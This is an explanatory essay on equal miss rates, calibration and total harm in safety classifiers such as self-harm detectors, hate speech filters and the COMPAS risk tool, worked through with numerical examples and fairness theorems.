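# Equal Miss Rates Across Groups and Total Harm in Safety Classifiers

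## What a safety classifier gets wrong, and for whom

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely a message, an account or a patient's record is to involve harm. Chatbot companies run classifiers on conversations to find users who may be suicidal, social media platforms use them to find hate speech, and hospitals use them to find patients at risk. All of them make mistakes, and the mistakes often affect some groups of people more than others. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness have proposed several standards for judging these differences. A common one is that a classifier should miss the same share of real cases in every group.

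Suppose a self-harm detector misses 20% of the people at risk in one group and 50% in another. Should its operator make the two rates equal, and would doing so leave more or fewer people undetected in total? People discussing these questions can easily misunderstand each other, because the group with the higher miss rate may have fewer missed people, and because "group" has at least four meanings in the literature.

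### Scores, thresholds and errors

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024), for example, treats it as the likelihood that a post is hate speech. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier scored the content as less severe than it was. The company's remedy was to adjust the thresholds.

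Take a self-harm detector running over 10,000 users in group A, with invented figures:

| Group A | Truly at risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 |

The base rate is the share of the group truly at risk: 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of those 200 whom the detector fails to flag: 40, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of the 9,800 others whom it flags anyway: 490, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 160 out of 650, or about 25%. (Much of the literature reports sensitivity or recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and calls the false alarm rate the false positive rate.)

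So three flags in four are wrong, even though the detector flags only one harmless user in twenty. The detector is working as intended, but harmless users outnumber those at risk by 49 to 1, so a small share of them is still more people than a large share of those at risk.

Real base rates are lower still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the message rate, a million messages contain 500 real cases. A detector with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 400 of them along with 9,995 harmless messages, so its precision would be just under 4%. OpenAI compared its position to testing for a rare disease and accepted some false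 alarms in order to catch a useful share of real cases.

Calibration is a property of the score, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated for a group if 10% of the group's cases scored at 10% are harmful, and likewise for every other score. If 2% of group A's cases are harmful, a classifier that scores all of them at 2% is calibrated but useless, because it cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor is always calibrated, but that a predictor can be calibrated and still be far from optimal.

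Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing who is truly at risk. In a live system nobody fully knows this, and missed cases are the hardest to learn about because a message without a flag may never reach a reviewer. Recorded labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another, a problem known as label bias. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) warn in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that if labels are wrong and no one can establish how, a group-by-group evaluation is meaningless, however carefully designed.

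### The rate of misses and the number of misses

Now add group B, with 1,000 users, the same 2% base rate and the same 5% false alarm rate. Twenty of its members are at risk and the detector misses ten of them. Group B's miss rate is 50% against group A's 20%, yet it has ten misses against group A's forty. The number of misses is a product:

misses = people in the group × base rate × miss rate

A group can therefore have a high miss rate but few misses, either because it is small, as here, or because its base rate is low. A third group as large as A but with a base rate of 0.1% would contain ten people at risk, and a detector that missed half of them would miss five.

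An operator who wants to find as many people as possible will look first at group A, where most of the missed people are. But a person in danger in group B has an even chance of being missed, however small the group is. Combining the groups hides this difference, because 50 misses among 220 people at risk is a miss rate of 23%, close to group A's. In an extreme example from Barocas and colleagues, a system that is right on all 90 cases from one group and wrong on all 10 from another has an overall accuracy of 90%.

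How large a gap looks also depends on how an evaluator reports it. Miss rates of 1% and 10% differ by nine percentage points, or by a factor of ten. Gaps are even harder to see in sensitivity figures. Sensitivities of 98% and 99% look similar, but a person at risk in the 98% group is twice as likely to be missed. Barocas and colleagues therefore favour reporting the miss rate, which is directly proportional to the number of people harmed.

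Equal error rates can produce very unequal numbers of errors. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a program that detects which group a post is directed at or about. Of 200 posts, 100 target one group and 20 target another. The program has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 30% for both groups. It therefore misses 20 posts that target the first group and 4 that target the second, but raises 30 false alarms for the first and 54 for the second. When it marks a post as targeting the first group, it is right 73% of the time, compared with 23% for the second.

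### Four meanings of "group"

In hiring or lending, each file describes one person, and that person bears the consequences of a mistake. In *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) point out that a single online post has an author, an audience and often a subject, and an error may hurt any of them. People who report posts also have a stake, since a system may discount their reports.

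For a self-harm detector, the group usually means the people who write the messages, and both kinds of error mainly affect them. A missed user gets no offer of help. The harm to a wrongly flagged user depends on what the flag triggers. On Claude.ai it brings up a banner with helplines, and Anthropic has its classifier flag even fictional scenarios about suicide, which makes sense when an unneeded banner causes only a moment's irritation. A mistaken alert to a parent is more serious, because the teenager loses some privacy and the parent is frightened. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says the company may sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, but that this is better than staying silent.

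For hate speech, the group more often means the people under attack. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* calculates each group's error rates on the posts that discuss that group, regardless of who wrote them. If the classifier misses an attack, the post stays up where its targets can read it. A false alarm harms the author, who may belong to the same group and may only have been describing abuse. Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Same Same, But Different*, prioritize the harm to targets, so they make recall a central measure. A post can attack several groups at once, which complicates adding up harm. If a missed post is counted for every group it attacks, the group counts will add up to more than the number of missed posts.

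The group can also be the people whom the system is meant to protect, and they may have written nothing. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. At that time it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Missing a real threat to others can harm the potential victim, and a false alarm can harm the user much more than an unwanted banner would. In a hospital, the protected person is the patient, who is affected by both kinds of error, although needless follow-up also takes staff time that another patient could have had.

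Finally, evaluators often sort cases by language or dialect, which is a property of the text. Who bears the errors then depends on the task. If a self-harm detector works badly in Portuguese, people who write in Portuguese bear its misses and false alarms. If the detector is for hate speech, the misses hurt whoever is attacked in Portuguese. The link between the language and the person affected can be even weaker. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less well in some languages than in others. The language is that of the report, which the patient did not write.

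A statement such as "the system misses more in group X" is therefore incomplete until we know which of these people X refers to. A change can even help a group in one role and hurt it in another. Neumann and colleagues cite reports that Facebook, after complaints of political bias, relaxed its misinformation standards for some conservative sources. As a result, conservative authors faced less scrutiny, but conservative readers became more likely to see false claims.

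### Two ways in which groups differ

The simplest difference between groups is the base rate, or how common harm is in each. Jones and Glocker give the example of a disease that is more common in one racial group because its members have had worse access to healthcare.

The other difference is presentation shift, where the same harm takes different forms. One person may write that they want to die, while another with the same intention uses an idiom that hardly appeared in the detector's training data. Gupta, Lee and colleagues observe that abuse varies with its target. Some follows a template that would fit any group's name, and some relies on demeaning terms specific to one minority. In another of Jones and Glocker's examples, clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same illness looks different on the scans.

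Differences in how common harmful messages are and in what they look like can affect miss rates in different ways. A detector that ignores group membership and applies one threshold to everyone will miss the same share of harmful messages in each group if those messages look the same, even if they are much more common in one group. If they look different, the miss rates will usually differ even when the base rates are identical. The two effects are harder to separate in forecasting. A hospital tool that predicts suicide attempts relies on risk factors that come before the event, so it tends to give lower scores to a group with fewer of those factors and miss a larger share of that group's attempts. Real groups often differ in both ways, which Pfohl and colleagues treat as a separate case.

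### Miss-rate parity and total harm

Miss-rate parity requires every group to have the same miss rate. Fairness researchers call it equal opportunity, and Neumann and colleagues recommend it as a check on whether a system gives some groups' claims too little scrutiny. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal false alarm rates. Several theorems show that equal error rates and calibration generally conflict when base rates differ between groups.

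Parity alone doesn't determine what the shared miss rate should be or how to reach it. In the example above, an operator could achieve parity by lowering group B's miss rate to 20%, which would find six more people, or by letting group A's rise to 50%, which would miss sixty more.

Hence the need for a second quantity. Total harm is the sum over all groups of misses and false alarms, each weighted by its cost:

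total harm = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm), added up over the groups

Groups A and B together have 50 misses and 539 false alarms. If a flag only brings up a banner, an operator might count one miss as equal to a hundred false alarms, which makes false alarms about a tenth of the total harm. If a flag sends police to someone's door, the operator might count a miss as equal to only five, and false alarms make up more than two thirds. Human review also changes the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, about a feature that can notify someone the user has chosen, promises that a trained person will review every notification before it is sent. That spares some users a mistaken alert, but it also limits the system to its review capacity, the number of flags that people can work through.

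The harm from an error may also differ between groups. An alert to a parent is a small matter in most homes but a serious one for a teenager whose parent is the source of the trouble.

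## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Much of the mathematics of unequal error rates grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often in both groups. Both claims were true, and researchers soon proved that a tool whose high-risk labels are right equally often in two groups will usually wrongly label people in one group high risk more often than people in the other.

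According to a recalculation in the notebook *fair test.ipynb*, the false alarm rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the miss rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The same arithmetic applies to a self-harm detector or a hate speech filter.

### The arithmetic of flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to an identity that holds for every classifier, good or bad. It follows from the four counts into which a classifier divides a group:

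| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | TP | FP |
| Not flagged | FN | TN |

Let the group have N members and a base rate of p, so that pN cases are harmful and (1 − p)N are harmless. Write FNR for the miss rate, FPR for the false alarm rate and PPV for precision. The correct flags are the harmful cases that the classifier does not miss:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, which was about three to one for group A in the earlier example:

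FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false alarm rate is FP divided by the number of harmless cases, (1 − p)N. Substituting for TP and cancelling N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this is (200/9,800) × (490/160) × 0.8, or 5%, as before.

The term p / (1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is a harmful case, and the operator has no control over it. If two groups have different odds but the same precision and miss rate, their false alarm rates must differ. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have base rates of 10% and 2%, and the detector has a 30% miss rate and 50% precision in both. In the first group, it catches 700 of 1,000 harmful cases and raises 700 false alarms among 9,000 harmless people, a false alarm rate of 7.8%. In the second, it catches 140 of 200 harmful cases and raises 140 false alarms among 9,800 harmless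 people, a rate of 1.4%.

The operator can choose which quantity will be unequal. In this table, the figure for the group with the 10% base rate comes first:

| Held equal | Miss rate | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and precision | 30% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 7.8% / 1.4% |
| Miss rate and false alarm rate | 30% / 30% | 84% / 50% | 1.4% / 1.4% |
| Precision and false alarm rate | 87% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 1.4% / 1.4% |

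Miss-rate parity holds in two of the three rows, so it is compatible with equal precision or with equal false alarm rates, but not with both. (There is an exception for a classifier that never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 100% in every group, and the base rates stop mattering.)

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in building the dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affected the false alarm and miss rates.

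### The theorem about scores

As Chouldechova points out, a calibrated score can have unequal precision across groups at a given threshold, because precision depends only on the flagged cases while calibration covers every score. If most of the flagged cases in one group score about 90% and most of those in another score about 55%, flags in the first group will be right more often, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability in both. So the identity alone does not show whether calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

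Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in each group.

The two conditions on average scores extend equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates to a classifier that gives a score instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and these two conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly.

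The idea of the proof is short. If 100 people have a score of 10% and the score is calibrated, ten of them are harmful cases, and their scores also add up to ten. Adding up over all the scores, the total score of a group equals its number of harmful cases. Call that number μ, and let x be the average score of the harmless cases and y that of the harmful ones. Then:

(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N and rearranging gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y), with the same odds as in Chouldechova's identity. With a base rate of 10%, x is (1 − y)/9. With a base rate of 2%, it is (1 − y)/49. Both groups can have the same x and the same y only if 1 − y is zero, which means that every harmful case scores 100% and every harmless case scores 0%. If harmful cases instead average 60% in both groups, harmless cases must average 4.4% in the group with the 10% base rate and 0.8% in the other.

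When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears, but presentation shift can still make the error rates differ.

More training data can't remove the conflict either, because the proof already assumes the classifier has the exact probability of harm for every combination of features. Only features that predict harm with certainty would remove it, and nobody has such features for suicide risk.

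Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score which comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the combinations of miss rate, false alarm rate and precision that the identity permits when each may differ somewhat between groups. When they allowed differences of up to five percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The number of combinations fell as the base rates moved further apart or away from 50%.

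They found the same pattern in real data. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, they could select any number of people and keep all three measures nearly equal. For one Ukrainian school examination, where the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students, they could not do this for any number without losing precision.

This is encouraging for common outcomes, but less so for safety classifiers. Bell and colleagues made their selections using the true outcomes, so they showed that suitable sets of flags exist, not that a detector could find them. A tolerance in percentage points also allows large relative differences when harm is rare. With base rates of 1% and 0.2%, and a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups, the false alarm rates are 0.7% and 0.14%. These are well within five percentage points of each other,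 but one is five times the other.

### Keeping calibration and equalizing one error rate

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a model trained only to predict accurately will often be calibrated for each group, so many operators have a calibrated score even if they didn't aim for one. The natural next step is to keep the calibration and equalize only the miss rate.

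Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, proved that this is sometimes possible, but only by making the classifier worse for the better-served group. They assume that the operator has already made the classifier as good as possible for each group, so it can't be improved for the worse-served one. They measure misses by average scores, so if a group's harmful cases have an average score of 60%, its "generalized" miss rate is 40%.

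Suppose harmful cases have an average score of 60% in the group with the 10% base rate and 30% in the group with the 2% base rate. The generalized miss rates are then 40% and 70%. To close the gap, the operator replaces the scores of a random 60% of the first group with that group's base rate, 10%. Harmful cases in that group now average 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as in the other group. The score is still calibrated, because 10% of the cases in a random sample of the group are harmful.

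The operator has thrown away the detector's information about each of those people. Someone with a score of 95% may now have a score of 10% because of a coin toss, and nobody in the other group is any better off. False alarms also get worse. For a calibrated score, the two generalized error rates rise and fall together, so the average score of harmless people in the first group goes up from 4.4% to 7.8%, which widens the gap with the second group's 1.4%. Pleiss and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, any calibrated way to equalize the miss rates has at least as many errors as the random one.

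Sometimes no solution exists. When Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize false alarms in COMPAS, white defendants would have needed scores less informative than giving everyone the base rate. In a heart disease dataset, errors already caused nearly equal harm to middle-aged and older patients, so equalizing that harm changed little. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates in most cases. They think it is even better to collect more data or better features for the group with the higher error rate, so that their assumption no longer applies.

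### Equal error rates for the decisions only

Average scores don't directly measure misses, because a person at risk gets help if the detector flags them, however high their score. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 51% helps them as much as a score of 99%. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) therefore required calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the final decisions, with one threshold for everyone. Both requirements can often be met even when base rates differ.

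A set of flags can come from some calibrated score if and only if, in every group, the precision is at least as high as the threshold and the share of harmful cases among the unflagged is below the threshold. These conditions are necessary because, for example, if everyone flagged at a 50% threshold has a calibrated score of at least 50%, at least half of them must be harmful cases. The conditions are also sufficient, because the operator can give each flagged person their group's precision as a score, and each unflagged person the share of harmful cases among the unflagged in their group.

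The middle row of the table above passes at a threshold of 50%, with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 1.4% in both groups. Flagged people would score 84% in one group and 50% in the other, and unflagged people would score 3.3% and 0.6%. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, since harmful cases now average about 60% in the first group and 35% in the second, but those averages no longer determine who gets help.

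Keeping the miss rate at 30% with this threshold requires an accurate detector, with a false alarm rate of no more than about 1.4% in both groups. The group with the lower base rate sets that limit. At a threshold of 20%, the limit would be 5.7%. A detector that can't meet the limit for either group will have a higher miss rate, and if it is weak enough there may be no useful solution. The designer also has to know the threshold in advance, at least roughly, and randomize some scores. Precision is still unequal, so a reviewer would find that flags are correct more often in one group than in the other.

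Reich and Vijaykumar removed the error gaps in COMPAS while keeping it calibrated, which Pleiss and colleagues could not do under their stricter definition. They also simulated a lender choosing among applicants with more and less education. Using the most accurate score, the lender turned down 20.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 33.9% of those with less. Equalizing these miss rates brought both to 27.3% and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. Requiring calibration as well did not increase the losses further.

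### Finite lists of criteria

No short list of standards is enough to establish that a detector is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, meeting any finite list of criteria always leaves another one that the groups fail. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people flagged.

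The proof treats the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction. A nonzero vector at right angles to every direction on a finite list satisfies all the criteria on that list, but a criterion that measures along the vector itself will detect the difference.

The same reasoning applies to miss rates, which are calculated from harmful cases only. Two groups can have equal miss rates at a threshold of 50% and very different ones at 30%, and equal rates at any finite number of thresholds don't guarantee equal rates at all the others. An operator who moves the threshold needs to measure the gap again.

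Matsui Smola and Smola call their result an insufficiency, in contrast to the incompatibilities found by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. Their insufficiency result holds even when base rates are equal. They also connect the two kinds of result. Suppose an operator demands equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates at every possible threshold, an infinite list of requirements. If base rates differ, a calibrated score can meet them all only if it is perfect, which is essentially Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion.

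The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any statistical difference between groups as potential unfairness, and many differences, such as message length, may not matter to anyone. Well-chosen criteria also capture much of the difference between groups. In the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

### What the theorems leave open

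Despite these results, an operator can still equalize miss rates alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed that this takes only one fixed threshold for each group, with no randomization. As the operator lowers a group's threshold, its miss rate falls from 100% to zero, passing through every value in between if the scores are finely graded. The scores don't change, so they stay calibrated. But the operator no longer treats equal scores equally, and may flag a message scored at 40% in one group but not in another. This reduces accuracy, and people disagree about whether calibration is morally required.

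The theorems also don't imply that total misses must rise. Chouldechova's identity relates rates within a group and contains no group sizes, so it can't determine a total. The result from Pleiss and colleagues comes closest, because their method does make one group's scores worse, but the number of misses still depends on the threshold. In the example above, the operator replaced 60% of one group's scores with a score of 10%. At a threshold of 50%, none of the people with replaced scores are flagged, and misses rise. At a threshold of 5%, all of them are flagged, so misses fall or stay the same while false alarms multiply.

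Whether parity leads to more deaths therefore depends on facts outside the theorems, mainly how many extra flags the operator can handle. A detector that only shows a helpline banner can flag more people in the group with the higher miss rate without removing anyone else's flags. If a fixed number of reviewers must read every flag, each extra flag displaces another, which might have identified a person in danger.

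## What equal miss rates do to the number of misses

If reviewers can read only a fixed number of flags and the scores are calibrated, equalizing miss rates can't lower the total number of misses and usually raises it. The operator misses the fewest cases by reviewing the highest scores first, regardless of group. The increase in misses from equalizing rates can be tiny or enormous, depending on the risk of the extra cases reviewers would read from the group with the higher miss rate. More reviewers or better scores can reduce both total misses and the gap in miss rates between groups.

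### Why one threshold misses the fewest

Suppose an operator reviews a case with a score of 4% and skips one with a score of 30%. If the scores are calibrated, reviewing the second case instead of the first catches 0.26 more harmful cases on average, with no extra reviewing. The operator can keep making such swaps until every reviewed case scores at least as high as every skipped one, which means that everyone faces the same threshold.

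The argument holds only if scores are calibrated within each group. If the classifier didn't recognize group B's idioms, and 20% of the group's cases with a score of 10% were harmful as a result, a common threshold would skip cases that deserved a review. The argument also applies only to rules based on the scores alone, so an operator with extra information about a case may do better.

When the number of reviews is fixed, the best choice of cases to review doesn't depend on how the operator weighs misses against false alarms. Let H be the number of harmful cases, R the number of reviews and T the number of harmful cases caught. There are H − T misses and R − T false alarms, so both fall as T rises. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves this for every measure of loss that assigns zero loss to correct decisions.

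An operator who does want to favour one group should still start from the highest scores within each group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses a similar exchange to show that any other policy is worse than some alternative by everyone's standards, even if people disagree about how much each group should count. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the point to partial parity and to rules that put the worst-off group first. The best available compromises always consist of a threshold for each group, whatever technique produced them. (For some measures of fairness, though not for miss rates, the best rule may select the people below a threshold.)

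### An example with two groups

Groups A and B have 10,000 cases each. The classifier sorts them into three score bands, and the scores are calibrated:

| Score | Cases in A | Harmful in A | Cases in B | Harmful in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 380 | 38 |
| 0.5% | 8,800 | 44 | 9,600 | 48 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 | 10,000 | 96 |

With 1,600 reviews, a common threshold covers the top two bands in both groups. Reviewers catch 248 of the 340 harmful cases and miss 92. The miss rate is 18% in group A (44 of 244) and 50% in group B (48 of 96).

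To reach parity, the operator has to move reviews from A's middle band to B's lowest band. Each one moved adds 0.1 misses in A on average and removes 0.005 in B. After n moves, the miss rates are equal when:

(44 + 0.1n) / 244 = (48 − 0.005n) / 96

At the solution of about 692 reviews, both groups have a miss rate of 46%, and total misses rise from 92 to about 158. Group A has 69 more misses and group B has three or four fewer, so almost all of the gap closes because group A is worse off. Closing only part of the gap adds fewer misses per percentage point, about two.

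The original gap arose even though the operator treated equal scores the same way in both groups. Half of B's harmful cases are in the lowest band, compared with 18% of A's. Camp (2025) proved that this pattern is general in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*. If the scores are calibrated and the ratio of A's cases to B's rises with the score, as it does here from 0.9 to 2.6 to 10, the group with the lower base rate has the higher miss rate at any common threshold that flags some cases but not all.

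Camp also proved that either the ratio of the miss rates is at least the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the false alarm rates is at least the ratio of the groups' harmless shares, or both. In the example, the miss rates differ by a factor of 2.8 and the base rates by a factor of 2.5. But when harm is rare, nearly everyone in both groups is harmless, so even a slight difference in false alarm rates satisfies the second condition. The theorem therefore predicts which group will have more of its harm missed, but not how much more.

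This is consistent with the earlier point that a group-blind detector misses the same share of each group's harmful messages if those messages look alike, because such a detector's scores are not calibrated within each group. If a suspicious phrase is equally common among harmful users in both groups, and equally common among harmless ones, it indicates a lower risk of harm in the group with the lower base rate. A group-blind detector gives the phrase the same score in both groups, so a single threshold on those scores amounts to a lower threshold on the real risk in the group with the lower base rate. This equalizes the miss rates but increases the total number of misses.

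### Flags without a limit

When nobody has to review the flags, the only limit on them is the cost of false alarms. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. Leaving a case with risk r alone costs r × c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − r) × c_FP. The operator should flag it when:

r > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general version in which correct decisions have benefits too. A benefit from catching a harmful case works like an addition to c_FN, and a benefit from leaving a harmless one alone works like an addition to c_FP. If c_FN, c_FP and the benefits are the same for everyone, so is the threshold.

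If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. In the example, the operator would flag the top two bands, the same 1,600 cases as before. If a miss is only as bad as five false alarms, the threshold is about 17%, and the operator would flag just the 220 cases in the top band and miss 230. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the operator would flag everyone, so there would be no misses and no gap.

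Without a limit on flags, the operator can lower B's miss rate to 18% and leave A's where it is. Catching the roughly 31 additional harmful cases this requires takes about 6,140 more flags in B's lowest band. Total misses fall by a third, from 92 to about 61. But if one miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, those 31 catches offset only about 3,100 of the roughly 6,110 false alarms added, so total harm rises by the equivalent of about 30 misses.

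If each flag needs a reviewer, the same change requires nearly five times the original capacity. Once the operator has the extra reviewers, however, assigning them to group B causes no more misses than assigning them to group A. The same 6,140 reviews would catch just as many people in A's lowest band, where the risk is also 0.5%, so the operator can choose between the groups on grounds of fairness alone. This depends on the riskiest unreviewed cases being equally risky in both groups. If A had unreviewed cases at 3%, using the new reviews on B would again mean more misses than necessary.

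Many systems have one threshold based on how bad each kind of error is and another based on how many cases they can review, and the higher of the two applies. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested this with a single threshold for all groups, varying the weights on misses, false alarms and the gap between groups. In more than 80% of the configurations, review capacity set the threshold and the weights made no difference.

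### Harms and flags that are not alike

So far, every miss has counted the same and every flag has been equally useful. If a missed threat of murder is worse than a missed insult, or if a flag helps some people more than others, the operator should rank cases by the harm that a review would prevent:

value of a review = risk × severity × chance that the flag prevents the harm

The exchange argument still works, but it now leads to a common threshold for this value. The risk thresholds can then differ between groups even without a fairness requirement. If flags prevent harm twice as often in group B as in group A, a case in B with a 10% risk deserves review as much as a case in A with a 20% risk. Flags can also achieve less in group B, for example if the helpline has no staff who speak that group's language. The operator would then save more people by hiring such staff than by moving the threshold.

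In the example, these differences would have to be very large to justify equal miss rates. A review in A's middle band is 20 times as likely to find a harmful case as one in B's lowest band, so moving a review from the former to the latter reduces total harm only if catching a case in B prevents more than 20 times as much harm as catching one in A.

Corbett-Davies and Goel list unequal harms among several reasons to depart from a single threshold. Another is that a decision's effect may depend on what happens to other people. A moderator who removes one abusive post from a pile-on of hundreds does little for the target, so adding up the value of separate reviews would be misleading.

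### Better scores for the worse-served group

Suppose 100 of the 9,600 cases in B's lowest band share an idiom that the classifier doesn't recognize, and 15 of those 100 are harmful. The whole band still has a harm rate of 0.5%, so the scores are calibrated, but these 100 cases are riskier than anything in the middle band.

An operator who learns to recognize the idiom can move 100 reviews from A's middle band to the 100 B cases that use it. Reviewers then catch ten fewer violations in A and fifteen more in B, so total misses fall from 92 to 87. B's miss rate drops from 50% to 34%, while A's rises from 18% to 22%. An operator following the common-threshold rule would make the same move, since the new scores put those 100 cases above the middle band.

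Full parity would take about 275 more reviews from group A and leave a miss rate of 33% in each group, with about 113 misses in total. That is far fewer than the 158 under parity with the old scores, but still more than the 87 that the operator could have achieved.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies agencies that screen part of a population to find the people in greatest need. It compares a small increase in the share of people screened with an equally small increase in the share of variation that the model explains. Screening more people usually found more of those in need than improving the model did, except when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation. Records of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. An agency deciding whether to spend money on better scores or more reviewers still has to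 compare the prices of the two.

Their guarantees may not carry over to rare harms. They assume either that the agency can screen no more people than are in need, or that at least 15% of the population is in need. The two-group example meets neither condition, because reviewers can read 8% of the cases and fewer than 2% are harmful. The next 100 reviews would catch half a harmful case on average, whereas learning the idiom would catch five more with no extra reviews.

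### Public safety in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, estimated how requiring parity in pretrial detention decisions affects public safety. They treated the problem as maximizing public safety subject to a fairness constraint. Without the constraint, the best rule is a single threshold for everyone. If detention rates or false alarm rates must be equal across racial groups, the best rule sets a different threshold for each group. They proved that both results hold whether detention has a fixed cost or the court can detain only a fixed number of people.

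They then took 3,377 defendants from the COMPAS data for Broward County, Florida, and trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, so for each low-risk person a rule detained, it released someone riskier. "Low-risk" here means the single-threshold rule would have released the person.

| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime |
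|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false alarm rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given similar prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

However, among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, the single threshold detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

None of these requirements is miss-rate parity, but equalizing misses would probably also shift detentions from black defendants to white ones. The estimates don't show by how much. They also depend on arrest records. If police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same offence, the model underestimates the risk from white defendants, and some of the harm that parity appears to cause is due to errors in the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offences.

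Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that parity can harm both groups. They suppose that the best threshold in Broward County is 25%, and calculate that equalizing false alarm rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. Courts would then jail some white defendants who should go free. Courts would also release some black defendants above the 25% threshold, and the victims of any violence would often come from those defendants' own communities. Similarly, with a self-harm detector, group A's extra misses are people in danger whom the operator could have found.

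### When parity costs little

Other programs have reached nearly equal miss rates with almost no loss of accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined four cases in which an organization could help only a fixed number of people, schools or buildings. In one, a Kansas county could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The original models reached a much larger share of the people in need from some groups than from others. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalize these shares, kept the length of the list fixed, and tested the thresholds on later data.

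Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases, and none of the changes was statistically significant. One point would still be five people on the Kansas list, and 100 on a list of 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador.

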